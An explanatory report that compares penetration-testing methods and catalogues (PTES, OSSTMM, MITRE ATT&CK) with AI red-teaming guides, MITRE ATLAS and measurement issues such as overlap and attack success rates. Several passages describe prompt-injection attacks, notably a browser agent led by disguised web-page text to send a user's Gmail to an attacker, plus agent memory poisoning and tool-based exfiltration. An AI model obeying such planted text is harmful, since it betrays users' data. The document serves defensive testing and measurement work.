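# Shared methods and open tools in AI red-teaming, compared with penetration testing

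## Penetration testing, AI red-teaming and what it means to share a method

A penetration test is an authorised attempt, within an agreed scope, to break into a computer system and report its weaknesses. *CHECK penetration testing*, a guidance page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares the test to a health check at the doctor's, which can reveal high blood pressure while there is still time to treat it.

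AI red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail, whether by breaching its security or by getting it to behave harmfully. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, when it modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour against a "blue team" representing the United States. Computer security practitioners later borrowed the term, and AI developers followed.

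During the 2020s, AI red-teamers gained catalogues of attack techniques, ranked lists of risks, written procedures and free tools, as penetration testers had before them. Testers who use the same lists and tools do not necessarily find the same flaws.

### One engagement of each kind

In May 2025 a company named Project 11 asked Cure53, a Berlin security firm, to test its web application (Heiderich and Orlita, 2025, *Pentest-Report Project 11 Web App UI, API & Infra 06.2025*). The two companies had to agree on the scope, meaning what the testers could attack, and the rules of engagement, meaning how they could attack it. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* treats these separately. The scope covered the pages users see, the interfaces other software uses to reach the service, and the hosting. Project 11 gave Cure53 its source code and documentation, and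 two testers spent five days on the work in early June.

They reported five findings, none above medium severity. The most serious was a flaw in the limit on how many requests one visitor may send. The service sat behind an intermediary server and read that server's address instead of the visitor's, so it counted all visitors as one, and a single person could use up everybody's allowance. The testers confirmed this by sending requests from one device until the limit took effect, after which the service also refused a second device at a different address. Each finding in the report has a number, a severity, an explanation and a remedy. Project 11 fixed all five during the test, and Cure53 checked the fixes.

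The AI engagement took place in April 2025, when Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine its Comet browser before launch. Comet contains an agent, an AI system that acts through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. According to *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), the testers began with a threat model, a map of where data sits and how an attacker might reach it. They identified two zones, the user's machine and Perplexity's servers, and traced how the agent's tools carried data between them.

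The testers then used prompt injection, in which an AI system reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user or operator. They identified four techniques, including text that posed as a security check and text that posed as a message from the user. They used these to build five working attacks. In each, when a user asked the agent to summarise a page the attacker controlled, the agent sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. The published account ends with five recommendations, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs.

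Both jobs had a client, a live target and advice at the end, but they produced different kinds of findings. Cure53 could point to a setting in the code, and anyone who repeated the test would see the same refusal. Trail of Bits described tendencies, reporting that the agent "often" obeyed certain text and was "more likely" to obey it when it was disguised in certain ways. One attack depended on spelling mistakes that the testers had made by accident. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the text as fraudulent and ignored it. A second tester who tried the same idea without the mistakes might have reported no flaw.

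AI red-teaming also goes beyond security to cover content harms, which have no close equivalent in penetration testing. A content harm is damage done by what a model says, such as dangerous advice or abuse, without any breach of security. It may result from a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

### Names, steps, tools and results

A taxonomy is a classified list of attacks, weaknesses or harms that gives testers shared names for them. In the catalogues of MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, a tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage and a technique is a way of achieving it. A tester who knows every name in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue must still decide where to start. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (Happe and Cito, 2023), a study of twelve professional testers, points out that ATT&CK is a taxonomy and not a full attack methodology.

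Testers can share steps through a methodology, a written procedure that sets out which steps to take, in what order, and what to report. Radack's *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) summarised one such procedure from NIST, the US standards agency. It has a planning phase, an execution phase in which testers identify and confirm weaknesses, and a final phase of analysis, reporting and repair. NIST recommended a "repeatable and documented" methodology because it brings consistency and helps new staff settle in. It also warned that no single technique gives a complete picture of a system's security.

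Procedures differ in how much they leave to the tester's judgement. In systematic testing, testers work through a prepared list of test cases, while in exploratory testing they decide for themselves where to look. NIST makes a similar distinction in its definitions for AI evaluation, between "model testing", which uses a pre-defined set of prompts, and "red teaming", which human testers carry out. In common usage, red-teaming also includes automated attacks.

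Tools can also be shared. Tools for testing AI systems, such as the open language-model testers garak and PyRIT, have two common parts that go by many names. A probe is a stored attack that the tool sends to a model, or a generator of such attacks. A scorer is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded, and is also called a detector, judge or evaluator.

Finally, testers may share results, in the sense that different people who examine the same target come back with the same findings.

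Buyers have good reason to treat common names, steps and tools as signs of a maturing field. A short list of findings may mean that the system is sound or that the tester did little work, and the client can seldom tell which. A written method at least gives the client something to check. Britain's CHECK scheme, which covers penetration tests for government and critical infrastructure, works on this principle. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* has sections on the testing company, technical methodology and how to write the report.

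In *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, Knowles, Baron and McGarr judged that the British penetration testing market of 2016 was still in "relative adolescence". They interviewed 54 providers, clients and industry bodies and concluded that clients received "ambiguous and inconsistent services". They found the problems in scoping and reporting, at the start and end of engagements, and wanted standards there more than for the hands-on attack. They also noted that nobody had yet reviewed empirically how effective penetration testing was in practice. The argument for standards therefore rested on making services clearer and the trade more professional, and hardly at all on evidence that standard methods make testers find the same flaws.

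That last step can fail in several ways. Testers may have a method and not follow it. Happe and Cito cite an earlier study by Van den Hout, who found that only one penetration-testing methodology was in widespread use and that testers disregarded its advice on structure. The names in a shared framework may also be too vague to guide testers. The Decoder, retelling a WIRED investigation, reported that some categories in NIST's framework proved too vague to be useful in an unpublished US red-teaming exercise. Finally, people can differ even after the same preparation.

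A contest run by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) in January 2026 shows how much results can differ among testers with the same training and rules. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), more than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to extract a hidden piece of text from each of seven simulated AI applications, once in English and once in a regional language. Everyone succeeded at least once in both languages, but only six people solved all seven applications in both. The organisers also saw identical prompts extract data on one occasion and fail on another. The contest lasted three hours and rewarded speed, and the underlying model varied by country, so the spread in results reflects more than skill. Every tester also had the same known targets, whereas testers who must first decide what to look for have more room to diverge.

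### Overlap, and the flaws that nobody found

A simple measure of shared results is overlap: the number of findings two testers share, divided by the number of distinct findings they made between them. Suppose that tester A finds 10 flaws, tester B finds 8, and 3 flaws appear in both reports. Together they have 10 + 8 − 3 = 15 distinct findings, so

overlap = 3 / 15 = 0.20

The same figures yield a rough estimate of how many flaws exist in total. Biologists count animals this way and call it capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, catch a second batch, and see what share of it carries a mark. Here A's findings are the marked animals. Of B's 8 findings, 3 carry the mark, or 37.5%. If B's findings are a fair sample of all the flaws, then A's 10 findings are also about 37.5% of the total, which gives

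estimated total = 10 × 8 / 3 ≈ 27

On this estimate about 12 flaws remain that neither tester found.

The calculation assumes that the testers are independent, so that A finding a flaw doesn't change B's chance of finding it, and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Neither assumption fully holds in real tests. Both testers find the obvious flaws and miss the obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. A shared method can have the same effect. Suppose A and B had both started with the same tool, and 6 of their findings had coincided instead of 3. Overlap would rise to 6/12 = 0.50 and the estimated total would fall to about 13, although the system contained the same number of flaws. If testers divide the target between them, their findings overlap little and the estimate is too high.

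Low overlap doesn't by itself prove careless work either. If the total really is about 27, A found 37.5% of the flaws and B found 30%, and two such testers would have an overlap of 0.20 by chance alone. Even independent testers who each found 80% of the flaws would have an overlap of only about 0.67 on average.

Comparing findings requires a way to tell when two of them are the same. The Comet test produced four techniques, five working attacks and one kind of damage. One firm might list that as five findings and another as one, so their overlap would depend on how each firm counted. A common taxonomy does help here, because it settles what to count.

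Overlap measures whether testers agree (consistency), not whether their results describe the system accurately (validity). Two testers can agree because both miss the same flaw. If two firms had tested Comet only by typing requests to the assistant, neither would have seen an attack that arrives through a web page, and both would have reported no flaws.

### Attack success rate

Since an AI system may resist an attack once and yield to it the next time, red-teamers often report a frequency instead of a list. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that the scorer counts as successful:

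attack success rate = successful attempts / all attempts

A count of harmful outputs is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* gives the example of 500 harmful outputs, which is a rate of 50% across 1,000 attempts but 0.005% across 10 million.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates may still not be comparable. Many studies send each harmful request many times and record a success if any try works. If a single try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98% when p is 1% and K is 392. The number 392 is from a published comparison in which a new jailbreak scored 0.89 and an older one 0.31. The new method was scored on the best of 392 responses per request,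 while the older method had only one.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each of a set of supposedly harmful requests to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times, without a jailbreak and at a setting that makes answers vary widely. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The rates in IMDA's report count every attempt, so they can't be fairly compared with a best-of-50 figure.

The scorer's mistakes distort the rate too. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the scorer recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

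t × α + f × (1 − α)

A worked example in the same paper has two systems that both actually fail half the time and a scorer that is right in 80% of cases on each. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the scorer's errors are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly missed failures on the other. Two laboratories using this scorer would reproduce each other's figures, and both would wrongly rank one system as safer.

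Red-teamers do not always need to measure how often an attack succeeds, because a single working attack proves that a weakness exists. The Comet testers set out to provide that kind of proof.

### How varied AI red-teaming was in 2024, and what has changed

Feffer and colleagues surveyed AI red-teaming and found that its practitioners shared little. They examined 104 research papers and six exercises, which covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a range of models at the DEF CON hacker conference. For the exercises, they had only the information that organisers had made public.

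Some teams were hand-picked experts, some were crowd workers or conference visitors, and some were language models that attacked other models. Crowd workers and visitors had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Under time pressure, crowd workers returned to subjects where harmful output was easy to get and could leave harder ones untouched. Organisers published examples of harmful output in only half the cases, and no exercise led a developer to withhold its model.

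The researchers did not agree on what counts as failure. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt with risks whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 with risks that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaks of private data. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting and warned that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater". They still saw value in the practice, since every exercise had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. They proposed a bank of questions to ask before, during and after a test: which version of the model is being tested, which threats are covered, who is on the team and what access they have, and whether anyone could reproduce the activity.

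Since then, outside testers have done more of the work, and more of it has followed common rules. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, non-public prototypes of its safeguards so that the institute's researchers could test them against biological misuse. In Singapore's contest, testers from 14 countries took part in a single programme. Practice inside companies has been less settled. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, more than half of whom had under a year's experience of it. The paper described how industry should carry out red-teaming as still an open question.

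## Two written methods for penetration testing, PTES and OSSTMM, and their AI counterparts

Penetration testing once lacked an agreed method too, so practising testers wrote their own. Two of the best known are the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) and the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual (OSSTMM). Both were created to help clients who could not tell what they had bought. PTES standardises the stages of a test, while OSSTMM is meant to standardise the results.

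### The Penetration Testing Execution Standard

PTES began in November 2010, when Christopher Nickerson of Lares Consulting read a "penetration test" report that a client had bought earlier. The report was only the output of a scan, an automated check for known weaknesses. Nickerson had seen hundreds like it and emailed other testers who had the same complaint. In interviews for Infosec Institute's *Standards for Penetration Testing*, Nickerson recalled that the group grew to more than 50 people, each with a decade or more in security. They wanted sellers and buyers to mean the same thing by "penetration test".

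*The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* divides the work into seven phases:

1. Pre-engagement interactions: the tester and client agree on the purpose, scope and rules.
2. Intelligence gathering: the tester collects information about the organisation and its systems.
3. Threat modelling: the tester works out who might attack the organisation and what they would want.
4. Vulnerability analysis: the tester looks for weaknesses.
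5. Exploitation: the tester uses a weakness to get in.
6. Post-exploitation: the tester finds out what that access is worth, such as which data or other machines it opens up.
7. Reporting: the tester sets out the whole process in terms the client can use.

The early phases help the tester judge how much the flaws found in the technical phases matter. For example, a tester who already knows that the payroll runs on an obscure server can see why a flaw in that server matters more.

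PTES leaves the content of each phase largely to the tester. For example, two testers might gather intelligence on the same online shop. One searches for forgotten web addresses and finds an old server, while the other studies what staff have posted about their work. Both have completed phase two, but only the first can later report a flaw in the old server.

The PTES group put its technical advice in a separate guide, which recommends particular tools and explains how to use them. A firm can therefore follow all seven phases of PTES without opening the guide. This is somewhat inconsistent with Nickerson's criticism of OSSTMM, an earlier standard. In the Infosec interview, Nickerson faulted OSSTMM for not explaining exactly how to do each type of test, and estimated that it addressed about 20% of what PTES discussed.

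It is unclear who maintains PTES or when it was last revised. An unofficial copy of its main page is labelled version 1.0, has no date or named maintainer, and lists version 2.0 as "in the works soon". Version 2.0 was meant to add levels of intensity, from a routine test of a web application to a full imitation of a determined attacker. These levels had still not been added in 2016, when Knowles and colleagues published their study of the British market.

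Supporters told Knowles and colleagues that levels would make tests easier to buy, because a provider who delivered less than the agreed level would be in breach of contract. One provider from outside the PTES group liked the idea but wanted freedom to deviate. If a level were too specific, clients might pay for work they did not need.

### OSSTMM and its score

Pete Herzog co-founded ISECOM, the organisation that publishes OSSTMM. Herzog told Infosec Institute that the manual was a response to "mysterious, proprietary methods", and compared security testing to dentistry, where the patient can't see what the dentist sees and has to take the diagnosis on trust. Herzog wanted clients to understand where their results came from.

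The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation for software security, summarises OSSTMM in *Penetration Testing Methodologies*. The manual has sections on five areas, called channels: people, physical premises, wireless signals, telecommunications and data networks. A tester might therefore try to talk a receptionist into opening a door as well as look for flaws in a website. The findings go into a Security Test Audit Report (STAR). OWASP recommends the manual as a supporting reference for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and not as a hands-on guide to testing applications.

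According to Herzog, OSSTMM specifies what to test, when and where, but not how. Testers had resisted instructions on how to test because they wanted room to be creative and did not want to answer for doing certain tests in certain ways. ISECOM also stopped defining types of test, such as "penetration test", after conflicts between marketers, testers, customers and other standards bodies. It dropped the lists of expected results from the main manual because they became vague and restrictive once the method had to work for any technology, but kept them in practical manuals for particular technologies.

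That left the results to standardise. OSSTMM measures a target's attack surface with a score called the rav, which weighs the points where an outsider can interact with the target against the controls that protect them, allowing for flaws in those controls. Herzog argued that clients could compare one company's OSSTMM report with another's, or with their own staff's results.

The claim holds only if the testers did comparable work. Imagine a company with 40 services that outsiders can reach, 8 of which have a flaw:

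| Tester | Services examined | Flaws found | Flaws per service examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| B | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| C | 40 | 4 | 10% |

All three testers examined the same company, and all three could fill in the report correctly. B had a narrower scope, and C covered everything but missed half the flaws, so any score based on their counts will differ between them. Measured by flaws per service, the company looks safest in C's report because C missed four flaws that A found. Using the same formula cannot correct for differences in what the testers examined or noticed.

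Herzog acknowledges that firms can still compete on "the thoroughness of the scope tested for the price", since OSSTMM standardises only the results. To compare two scores, a client therefore has to know what each firm tested and how thoroughly. The score is more useful for tracking one system over time, if the scope and the testers' effort stay about the same.

Herzog saw arguments for and against standardising the "how" as well. Clients would find it easier to choose a provider, because often only the price would differ. But new testers might treat the prescribed steps as all they had to do, and testers could take false comfort from completing every step without getting in. Rob Havelt, who ran penetration testing at Trustwave's SpiderLabs, helped review PTES but promised to campaign against it if it ever became a compulsory checklist. He was just as hostile to companies that ran a few automated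 tools and called the result a penetration test.

Tim Grance of NIST welcomed PTES and recommended using it alongside NIST's guidance, including Special Publication 800-115, the testing guide that Radack summarised. He cautioned that no guideline could cover every situation. Nickerson thought the NIST guide was even more limited than OSSTMM in explaining how to carry out a test.

### What British providers did with these methods

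Knowles and colleagues asked 32 people from testing companies which written methods they used. Sixteen mentioned OWASP, 10 OSSTMM, 6 PTES and 3 NIST. None followed one published method exclusively. One provider described the company's approach as "a combination of everybody's", and another dismissed NIST's guide as "old and invalid". The researchers suspected that some providers named these methods mainly to show that they had outside influences. CHECK and CREST, an industry body that certifies testing companies, required members to have a defined methodology, but each company could write its own.

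Interviewees disagreed about what a penetration test was. Some providers did not exploit weaknesses by default. They checked that a flaw was real and then reasoned about what an attacker could do with it, so a client could buy a "penetration test" that included no exploitation. Others thought exploitation was part of the job. Eighteen providers and five clients supported agreed definitions of the different services.

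Scoping looked more uniform. Most companies used questionnaires, wrote similar proposals and went through the same basic stages. But several clients who needed CHECK tests said that other organisations deliberately narrowed the scope because the scheme punished organisations for the problems testers found. Even skilled testers will not report flaws in systems that the client has excluded from the test.

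Reports also had similar outlines, with one part for managers and another for technical staff, but clients rated their quality anywhere from "very impressed" to "atrocious". One client complained that reports were often little more than the output of Nessus, a vulnerability scanner, saved as a PDF. Nine providers included a proof of concept, such as a command the client could run to reproduce the flaw, and seven included some analysis of root causes. Without these, a client may fix one instance of a problem and see the problem return in next year's report.

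Scoring methods also varied. Many providers used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of individual flaws, but some adapted it or replaced it with their own scale, objecting that it ignored chains, in which several moderate flaws combine into a serious one. Clients found it hard to compare providers or to track their own progress from year to year. Herzog had offered the rav for such comparisons, but the researchers did not list it among the scoring methods. Providers strongly opposed a compulsory score because they regarded their own as a selling point.

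Knowles and colleagues recommended standardizing definitions of services, guidelines for reports, and guidance for auditors on using test results as evidence under ISO 27001.

The study's evidence is better on the first and last stages of an engagement than on the middle. The researchers knew that testers were hostile to standards for the technical work, so they designed the study to concentrate on other stages. They also relied on interviews and did not compare two companies' work on the same system, so the study cannot show whether the hands-on testing was consistent. The research was a partnership with the British Standards Institution, which publishes standards and employed one of the three researchers.

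### Written procedures for AI red-teaming

Several written procedures for AI red-teaming came out within a few years. OWASP published its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) in January 2025, with sections on scope, risks and the differences between traditional and AI red-teaming. In its announcement, OWASP (2025) called the guide a "structured, risk-based methodology" that covered flaws in the model itself, prompt injection and problems in how a model connects to other systems.

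PTES follows the order in which a tester works, while the OWASP guide also divides a test by the part of the system being tested. According to a summary in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, testers evaluate the model, look for exploitable components in the deployed system, and then examine how AI components interact in live business processes. Each phase has a checklist. This division helps testers locate a failure such as the one in Comet, which lay partly in the model and partly in the agent's access to Gmail.

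The guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) follows a similar progression. Testers develop attack scenarios and try individual prompts. They then work out the specific attacks and procedures for each scenario, and finally attack the whole system. A tester who stopped after the individual prompts could report that a model had given a bad answer, but not whether an attacker could exploit it. The guide covers both automated tools and manual work.

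OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* gives a shorter, general sequence: setting objectives, working through threats and attack scenarios, testing, and assessing risk. The AI Exchange also worked with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, on a separate guide to red-teaming agents. MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on AI-related cyber threats, red-teaming practices* reports that South Korea has issued a guideline on operating AI red teams.

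An international technical specification on AI red-teaming, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, is also in development. South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute proposed it and serves as its editor, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*. In 2016, by contrast, Knowles and colleagues found that an international standards committee had considered a penetration-testing methodology but had none in development.

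The scope of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* includes terminology, risks and attack vectors, methods for planning and carrying out a test, and procedures for reporting. The document is meant to apply to every type of AI system. Detailed instructions are hard to write for such a broad range, because a chatbot and a system that reads medical scans fail in different ways. ISECOM had the same problem with OSSTMM, whose lists of expected results stopped being useful when it expanded to cover any technology.

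The specification is still a draft. ISO and its partner body, the IEC, registered the project on 15 April 2025. In August 2026, *Artificial intelligence*, the project page at Germany's standards body, DIN, still listed it as an approved work item, an early stage before the committee votes on a text. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, a draft on judging the quality of text-generating systems, already builds on the specification (Part 7) for its treatment of red-teaming.

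### The closest match to PTES

The nearest AI counterpart to PTES is OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October. It has eight phases and covers models, applications and agents. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase when the draft was open for public comment in July. The table sets those phases beside PTES and gives examples of similar steps elsewhere.

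| PTES phase | Phase in the OWASP manual | Example from another document |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-engagement interactions | Planning and scoping: objectives, team skills, rules of engagement | OWASP AI Exchange: define objectives and scope |
| Intelligence gathering | Reconnaissance and fingerprinting: for example, inferring the model family from how it refuses requests | OWASP AI Exchange: understand the AI system |
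| Threat modelling | Surface mapping: entry points, flows of data, guardrails and known threats | OWASP AI Exchange: identify potential threats |
| Vulnerability analysis | No separate phase; surface mapping produces the test plan | Japan AISI: develop attack scenarios |
| Exploitation | Exploitation: prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned data and other attacks | Japan AISI: attack with individual prompts, then attack the whole system |
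| Post-exploitation | Two phases: persistence and escalation, then impact | – |
| Reporting | Evaluation and reporting | ISO/IEC draft: document and report findings |
| None | Remediation: turn successful attacks into repeatable tests and monitoring rules | ISO/IEC draft: make red-teaming part of the AI system's life cycle |

AI red-teaming follows much of the same sequence as penetration testing. In both, the tester agrees on a scope, studies the target, attacks it and reports, but the work within these steps differs. For example, persistence on an ordinary network might mean that an intruder leaves a hidden program behind to get back in later. With an AI agent, the tester checks whether an attack can outlast a single chat by corrupting the agent's memory or tools.

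The manual covers more of the work after the report than PTES does. Testers hand over successful attacks as regression tests, which developers run whenever they change the system to see whether an old failure has returned. Knowles and colleagues had found that most penetration testers preferred to sell the client a retest. With AI systems, an attack that works one time in twenty can easily fail in a single check, so developers need to repeat each attack many times before they conclude that a fix has worked.

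Reporting differs most, because AI red-teamers often report how frequently an attack works. The measures NeuralTrust listed from the draft include the attack success rate and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. Testers can compare pass@k figures only if they used the same k.

The draft also included recall and the false-positive rate. Applied to a scorer, recall is t in the formula for the measured success rate, and the false-positive rate is f. A reader who has both can rearrange that formula to estimate the true success rate:

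true rate = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, where the true failure rate was 50% for both systems and the measured rates were 60% and 46%, the figures imply that t is 90% and f is 30% for the first system, and 76% and 16% for the second. The correction then gives

(0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50

(0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50

The correction removes the false difference between the systems, but it works only if testers measure t and f separately for each system by having people check a sample of the scorer's decisions. A single accuracy figure would not have helped, because the scorer was right 80% of the time on both systems.

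## MITRE's catalogues of attack techniques for networks and for AI

Testers who follow the same phases also need common names for what they do in each one. Network testers and defenders can use the names in ATT&CK, MITRE's free catalogue of what intruders have done in real attacks. MITRE has since built a second catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. ATT&CK has the longer record, and researchers have checked whether companies use its names consistently.

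### How ATT&CK turns intrusions into names

MITRE began ATT&CK in 2013 for its own research on detecting intruders and released it to the public in 2015. MITRE's staff build the catalogue from reports of intrusions. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) explains that the staff collect procedures, the specific things that known groups of attackers did. They assign each procedure to a technique and group the techniques under the tactics they serve. Many techniques also have sub-techniques, narrower versions of the same method.

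Suppose an intruder gains access to a Windows computer by emailing an employee a document that contains malicious code. An analyst could record this step and the next three as follows.

| Procedure | Tactic | Technique | Sub-technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails an employee a malicious document | Initial Access | Phishing (T1566) | Spearphishing Attachment (T1566.001) |
| Takes over the rights of a more privileged program through a "named pipe" | Privilege Escalation | Access Token Manipulation (T1134) | Token Impersonation/Theft (T1134.001) |
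| Runs the Windows program wevtutil.exe to delete event logs | Defense Evasion | Indicator Removal (T1070) | Clear Windows Event Logs (T1070.001) |
| Sends stolen files out by an email protocol on an unusual port | Exfiltration | Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048) | Exfiltration Over Unencrypted Non-C2 Protocol (T1048.003) |

A named pipe is a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. C2, or command and control, is the link through which an intruder directs a compromised computer. Anyone who reads T1070.001 in another company's report knows that an intruder cleared the Windows event logs, whatever program they used. Some techniques serve more than one aim. Access Token Manipulation, for example, has appeared under both Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion, so the analyst has to judge what the intruder wanted.

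According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of the catalogue, released in October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone. It also covers 178 groups of attackers and 57 campaigns against such networks.

ATT&CK's names had authority because they came from observed attacks. MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that the catalogue includes only information that analysts have repeatedly verified, and that it may therefore lack a group's newest methods. The numbers were free to use and let people refer to the same technique even when their companies described it differently.

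Companies that sell detection software then built the numbers into their products. Their alerts usually carry an ATT&CK label showing where the event might fit in an attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advises analysts to add these labels to their reports. In a 2020 survey that Virkud and colleagues cite, 57% of the security professionals who responded used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked. MITRE (2026) calls the catalogue a "common language" for defence.

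### Do ATT&CK's users label the same attack alike?

Virkud and colleagues tested ATT&CK as a common language across three commercial products: Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. Each product searches records of computer activity using rules, such as one that raises an alert when somebody uses wevtutil.exe to clear logs. The companies' analysts write the rules and usually choose each rule's ATT&CK labels by hand.

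The researchers collected 2,251 labelled rules in October 2022. They searched the rules' descriptions for the names of particular threats (malware, groups of attackers and known software flaws) and checked the matches by hand. They found 191 threats, 37 of which appeared in the rules of at least two products, and compared the techniques that each product had assigned to those 37. They left out sub-techniques, which the companies did not commonly use.

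For 19 of the 37 threats, no two products shared a technique label. The products matched completely on only one threat. Across all the threats, they agreed on 37 of 296 labels (12.5%). For the nine threats that appeared in all three products, the three agreed on 4 of 141 labels.

Some of this disagreement probably arises because the companies' rules detect different behaviour, not because they label the same behaviour differently. For example, the attack group FIN7 uses many methods, and each company may have looked for different ones. Splunk's rules for FIN7 carried nine technique labels, Elastic's three and Carbon Black's two, with none in common. The 12.5% therefore does not measure how often analysts give the same behaviour different names. Virkud and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give examples in which the behaviour was the same.

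One example is the named-pipe step in the table above. Splunk published a sample command that would set off rules in all three products. Elastic and Carbon Black labelled the behaviour Access Token Manipulation. Splunk labelled it Command and Scripting Interpreter, because the intruder types a command, and Create or Modify System Process. All of these labels are defensible. But if Elastic and Splunk were two testers who had each reported this one event, a comparison of their labels would give

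overlap = 0 / 3 = 0

In another example, Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup.exe, a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic placed this behaviour under Command and Control, and Splunk under Exfiltration. An analyst using Elastic might therefore conclude that the intruder was trying to control the computer, while one using Splunk might conclude that the intruder was stealing data from it.

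The researchers also found inconsistent labels within single companies. Carbon Black had two rules for the NotPetya malware, and every event that triggered the narrower rule would also trigger the broader one, but only the broader rule had a label for stealing passwords from the operating system.

A common taxonomy doesn't settle what testers should count unless they apply it the same way. When two testers give one flaw different labels, they appear to have found two flaws. Different attacks can also share labels, and a list of techniques could reduce the five Comet attacks to the same two or three names. To tell whether two testers found the same thing, a reader needs the procedures as well as the labels.

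Virkud and colleagues were more concerned about coverage, the share of ATT&CK techniques for which a product has at least one rule. Vendors advertised their coverage, and a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". The three products covered between 48% and 55% of techniques. When the researchers counted only rules that Splunk and Elastic rated high risk, coverage in those two products fell to about a quarter.

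Full coverage would not have been a sensible goal anyway. Of the 191 techniques in the version of ATT&CK that the researchers used, 53 had no rule in any of the three products. The researchers judged the available detection methods ineffective for 21 of these, often because MITRE warned of false alarms or other difficulties. Another 13 involved systems that software on an employee's computer cannot monitor. Even a technique with a rule is only partly covered, because an attacker may carry it out in a way that the rule does not detect.

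MITRE's staff agreed that ATT&CK was not a checklist, and one of them suggested that varied labels might be a good thing. That is reasonable when an experienced analyst uses a label to explain an incident and can look at the underlying activity, but less convincing when buyers compare products by their totals or clients compare testers by the techniques in their reports.

### From the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix to ATLAS

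MITRE, Microsoft and other contributors created the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in October 2020. MITRE relaunched it in 2021 as ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes an ATLAS case in which Microsoft's own red team attacked a model that allocated cloud computing resources. The team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, found inputs that the copy handled wrongly, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

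An analyst could use ATT&CK to describe part of that exercise, but not the copying of the model. ATLAS therefore keeps ATT&CK's structure and adds two tactics to the 14 that correspond to ATT&CK's. These are AI Model Access, which covers anything from sending queries to having the model's files, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as building a copy to practise on. Unlike OWASP's lists, which rank risks, ATLAS describes what attackers do, so it is a poor fit for harms that involve no attacker.

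The catalogue has grown quickly, especially since 2025. The counts below come from MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* for the end of 2025. For May 2026, the technique count comes from MITRE's data file (2026) and the case study count from CyberDefenders.

| ATLAS release | Techniques, without sub-techniques | Case studies |
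|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 30 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 84 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 101 | 57 |

The September 2025 release also introduced a field called "technique maturity", which shows how good the evidence for a technique is. It has three levels:

- Feasible: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: a red team or a demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic AI system.
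- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The same release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE developed several of them, which cover attacks involving AI agents, with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. One is AI Agent Context Poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in an agent's memory or in a conversation to affect what the agent does later. Another is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which the attacker gets an agent to send data out through a tool it is allowed to use, such as email. This happened in the Comet test, five months before the technique's name appeared in ATLAS.

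According to Zenity, the first ATLAS update of 2026 continued the work on agents that act across tools, identities and memory. In January, MITRE created entries including Poisoned AI Agent Tool, which covers cases where a victim's agent calls a tool that an attacker has tampered with. By May, ATLAS had moved to monthly releases, as Cunningham and Dotter (2026) announced in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. They also described a filter that lets users sort the catalogue by maturity.

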